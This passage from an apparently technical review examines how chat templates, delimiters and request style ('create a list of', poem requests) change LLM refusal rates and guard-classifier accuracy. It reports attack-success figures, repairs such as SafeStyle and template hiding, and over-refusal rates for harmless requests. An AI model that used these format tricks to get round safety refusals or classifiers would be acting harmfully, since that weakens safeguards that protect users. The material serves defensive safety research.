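In the second part of the method, the developers found which words in harmful requests most affected the model's refusals and had GPT-4o write harmless requests with the same words. They then trained the model to answer these requests helpfully. The table shows how the two parts worked when used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The safety figures are the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, averaged over three benchmarks.

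| Fine-tuning | Safe with template | Safe without template | Gap (points) | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 90.2% | 77.4% | 12.8 | 48.7% |
| Hidden template only | 91.1% | 86.2% | 4.8 | 48.0% |
| New harmless requests only | 85.9% | 71.5% | 14.4 | 28.0% |
| Both | 86.1% | 82.5% | 3.6 | 33.7% |

Hiding the template raised safety without the template by almost 9 points and did not lower safety with it. The full method has the smallest gap between the two, partly because its safety with the template fell by 4 points. The new harmless requests apparently caused this, but they also made the model much less likely to refuse harmless users, so a developer may well accept the drop.

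Before safety training, the same DeepSeek model handled 46.4% of harmful requests safely with the template and 45.2% without it, a gap of only 1.2 points. Standard fine-tuning added 43.8 points with the template and 32.2 without it. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore carried over to requests without a template, but the training also created most of the final gap between the two rates.

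The gap is a poor measure on its own, because it also shrinks when safety with the template gets worse. With fine-tuning, the full method roughly halved the gap on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but safety without the template fell from 87.8% to 84.7%. On Qwen3-4B, it fell from 79.0% to 75.2%. With reinforcement learning, safety without the template rose from 87.9% to 91.3% on the 14-billion-parameter model and from 86.1% to 92.9% on Qwen3-4B, and stayed at 93.4% on the 7-billion-parameter model.

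The tests without a template closely match the training examples in which the template was hidden. They show that training can make refusals work without the template as well as with it, but they don't cover other conditions, such as another company's chat template.

### Style in the wording of a request

"Format" can also mean the style of answer a user asks for. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied phrases such as "create a list of", which appear in both harmless and harmful requests. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed the style phrase from each. Of 36 chat models, 32 had a higher attack success rate (ASR) with the phrase than without it.

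A style phrase, unlike a delimiter, is part of what the user says, so removing it would count as a change of content in a paired format test. A model can reasonably respond differently to a request for a list of snacks and to the bare word "snacks". Some of the effect may arise because a bare topic is hardly a request, although Xiao and colleagues also found the effect when they added their own style phrases in a controlled test.

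When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists, its attack success rate rose most on harmful requests for lists. Fine-tuning on harmless requests for poems likewise raised it most on harmful requests for poems. Every list request in the training data had a helpful answer, so the model learned to treat the style as a sign that it should comply. A classifier can similarly learn to treat a delimiter as a sign of safety if the delimiter appears only in safe conversations in its training data.

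The proposed repair, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with safe responses, written in the style of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on 10,000 poem requests raised Llama's ASR on harmful poem requests by 39 points. The increase was 17 points when safety examples in their original wording were added, and with SafeStyle the ASR fell by 1.5 points. Lyu and colleagues had found the same limit when they added ordinary safety examples to maths data. The ASR fell from 11% to 0.25% on direct requests, but only from 22% to 14% on harmful requests that resembled the maths problems.

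### What applies to separate classifiers

Few of these methods vary the delimiters, and the one that mixes whole formats does so without any safety examples:

| Method | How it works | Delimiters in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leong and colleagues' detachment | Changes the model's internal state while it answers | No training |
| Lyu and colleagues' rule | Adds a safety prompt only after fine-tuning | One set |
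| Mixed-format distillation | Teaches harmless tasks in two formats | Two formats |
| ROPD | Imitates the original model on harmful requests | One set |
| DeShortcut-Align | Trains the same safe response twice | Visible or hidden |
| SafeStyle | Matches the style of safety examples to the other data | Varies wording only |

Adversarial training can include changes to the template. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that this training greatly reduced one chat model's template-related weakness but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.28 to 6.02.

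A classifier such as Shieldstral, which takes its score from the first token after the prompt, probably also forms its assessment at the closing tokens of its outer template. This matters less than in a chat model because operators rarely change the outer template. The experiments on closing tokens provide no evidence about the inner rendering.

Using the original model as a teacher, as ROPD does, could help when a developer has conversations without safety labels. The developer would score each conversation with the original classifier in its training format, then train a new version to give the same score when the conversation is in other formats. As with Llama 2's refusals, the new version would also learn the original's mistakes.

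Hiding delimiters is harder to transfer to classifiers. A chat model can usually recognise a harmful request without its template, but a classifier needs the speaker labels to identify whose words to judge. Hiding the delimiters would be reasonable for single prompts. For conversations, replacing them with other labels preserves the information about who said what.

Developers who fine-tune an existing guard on their own data should test it in formats that the new data doesn't use. The distilled Gemma model looked almost unchanged in its chat template, but its ASR doubled in the plain format. A guard could lose accuracy in its original format in the same way, and testing only in the developer's format would not reveal this.
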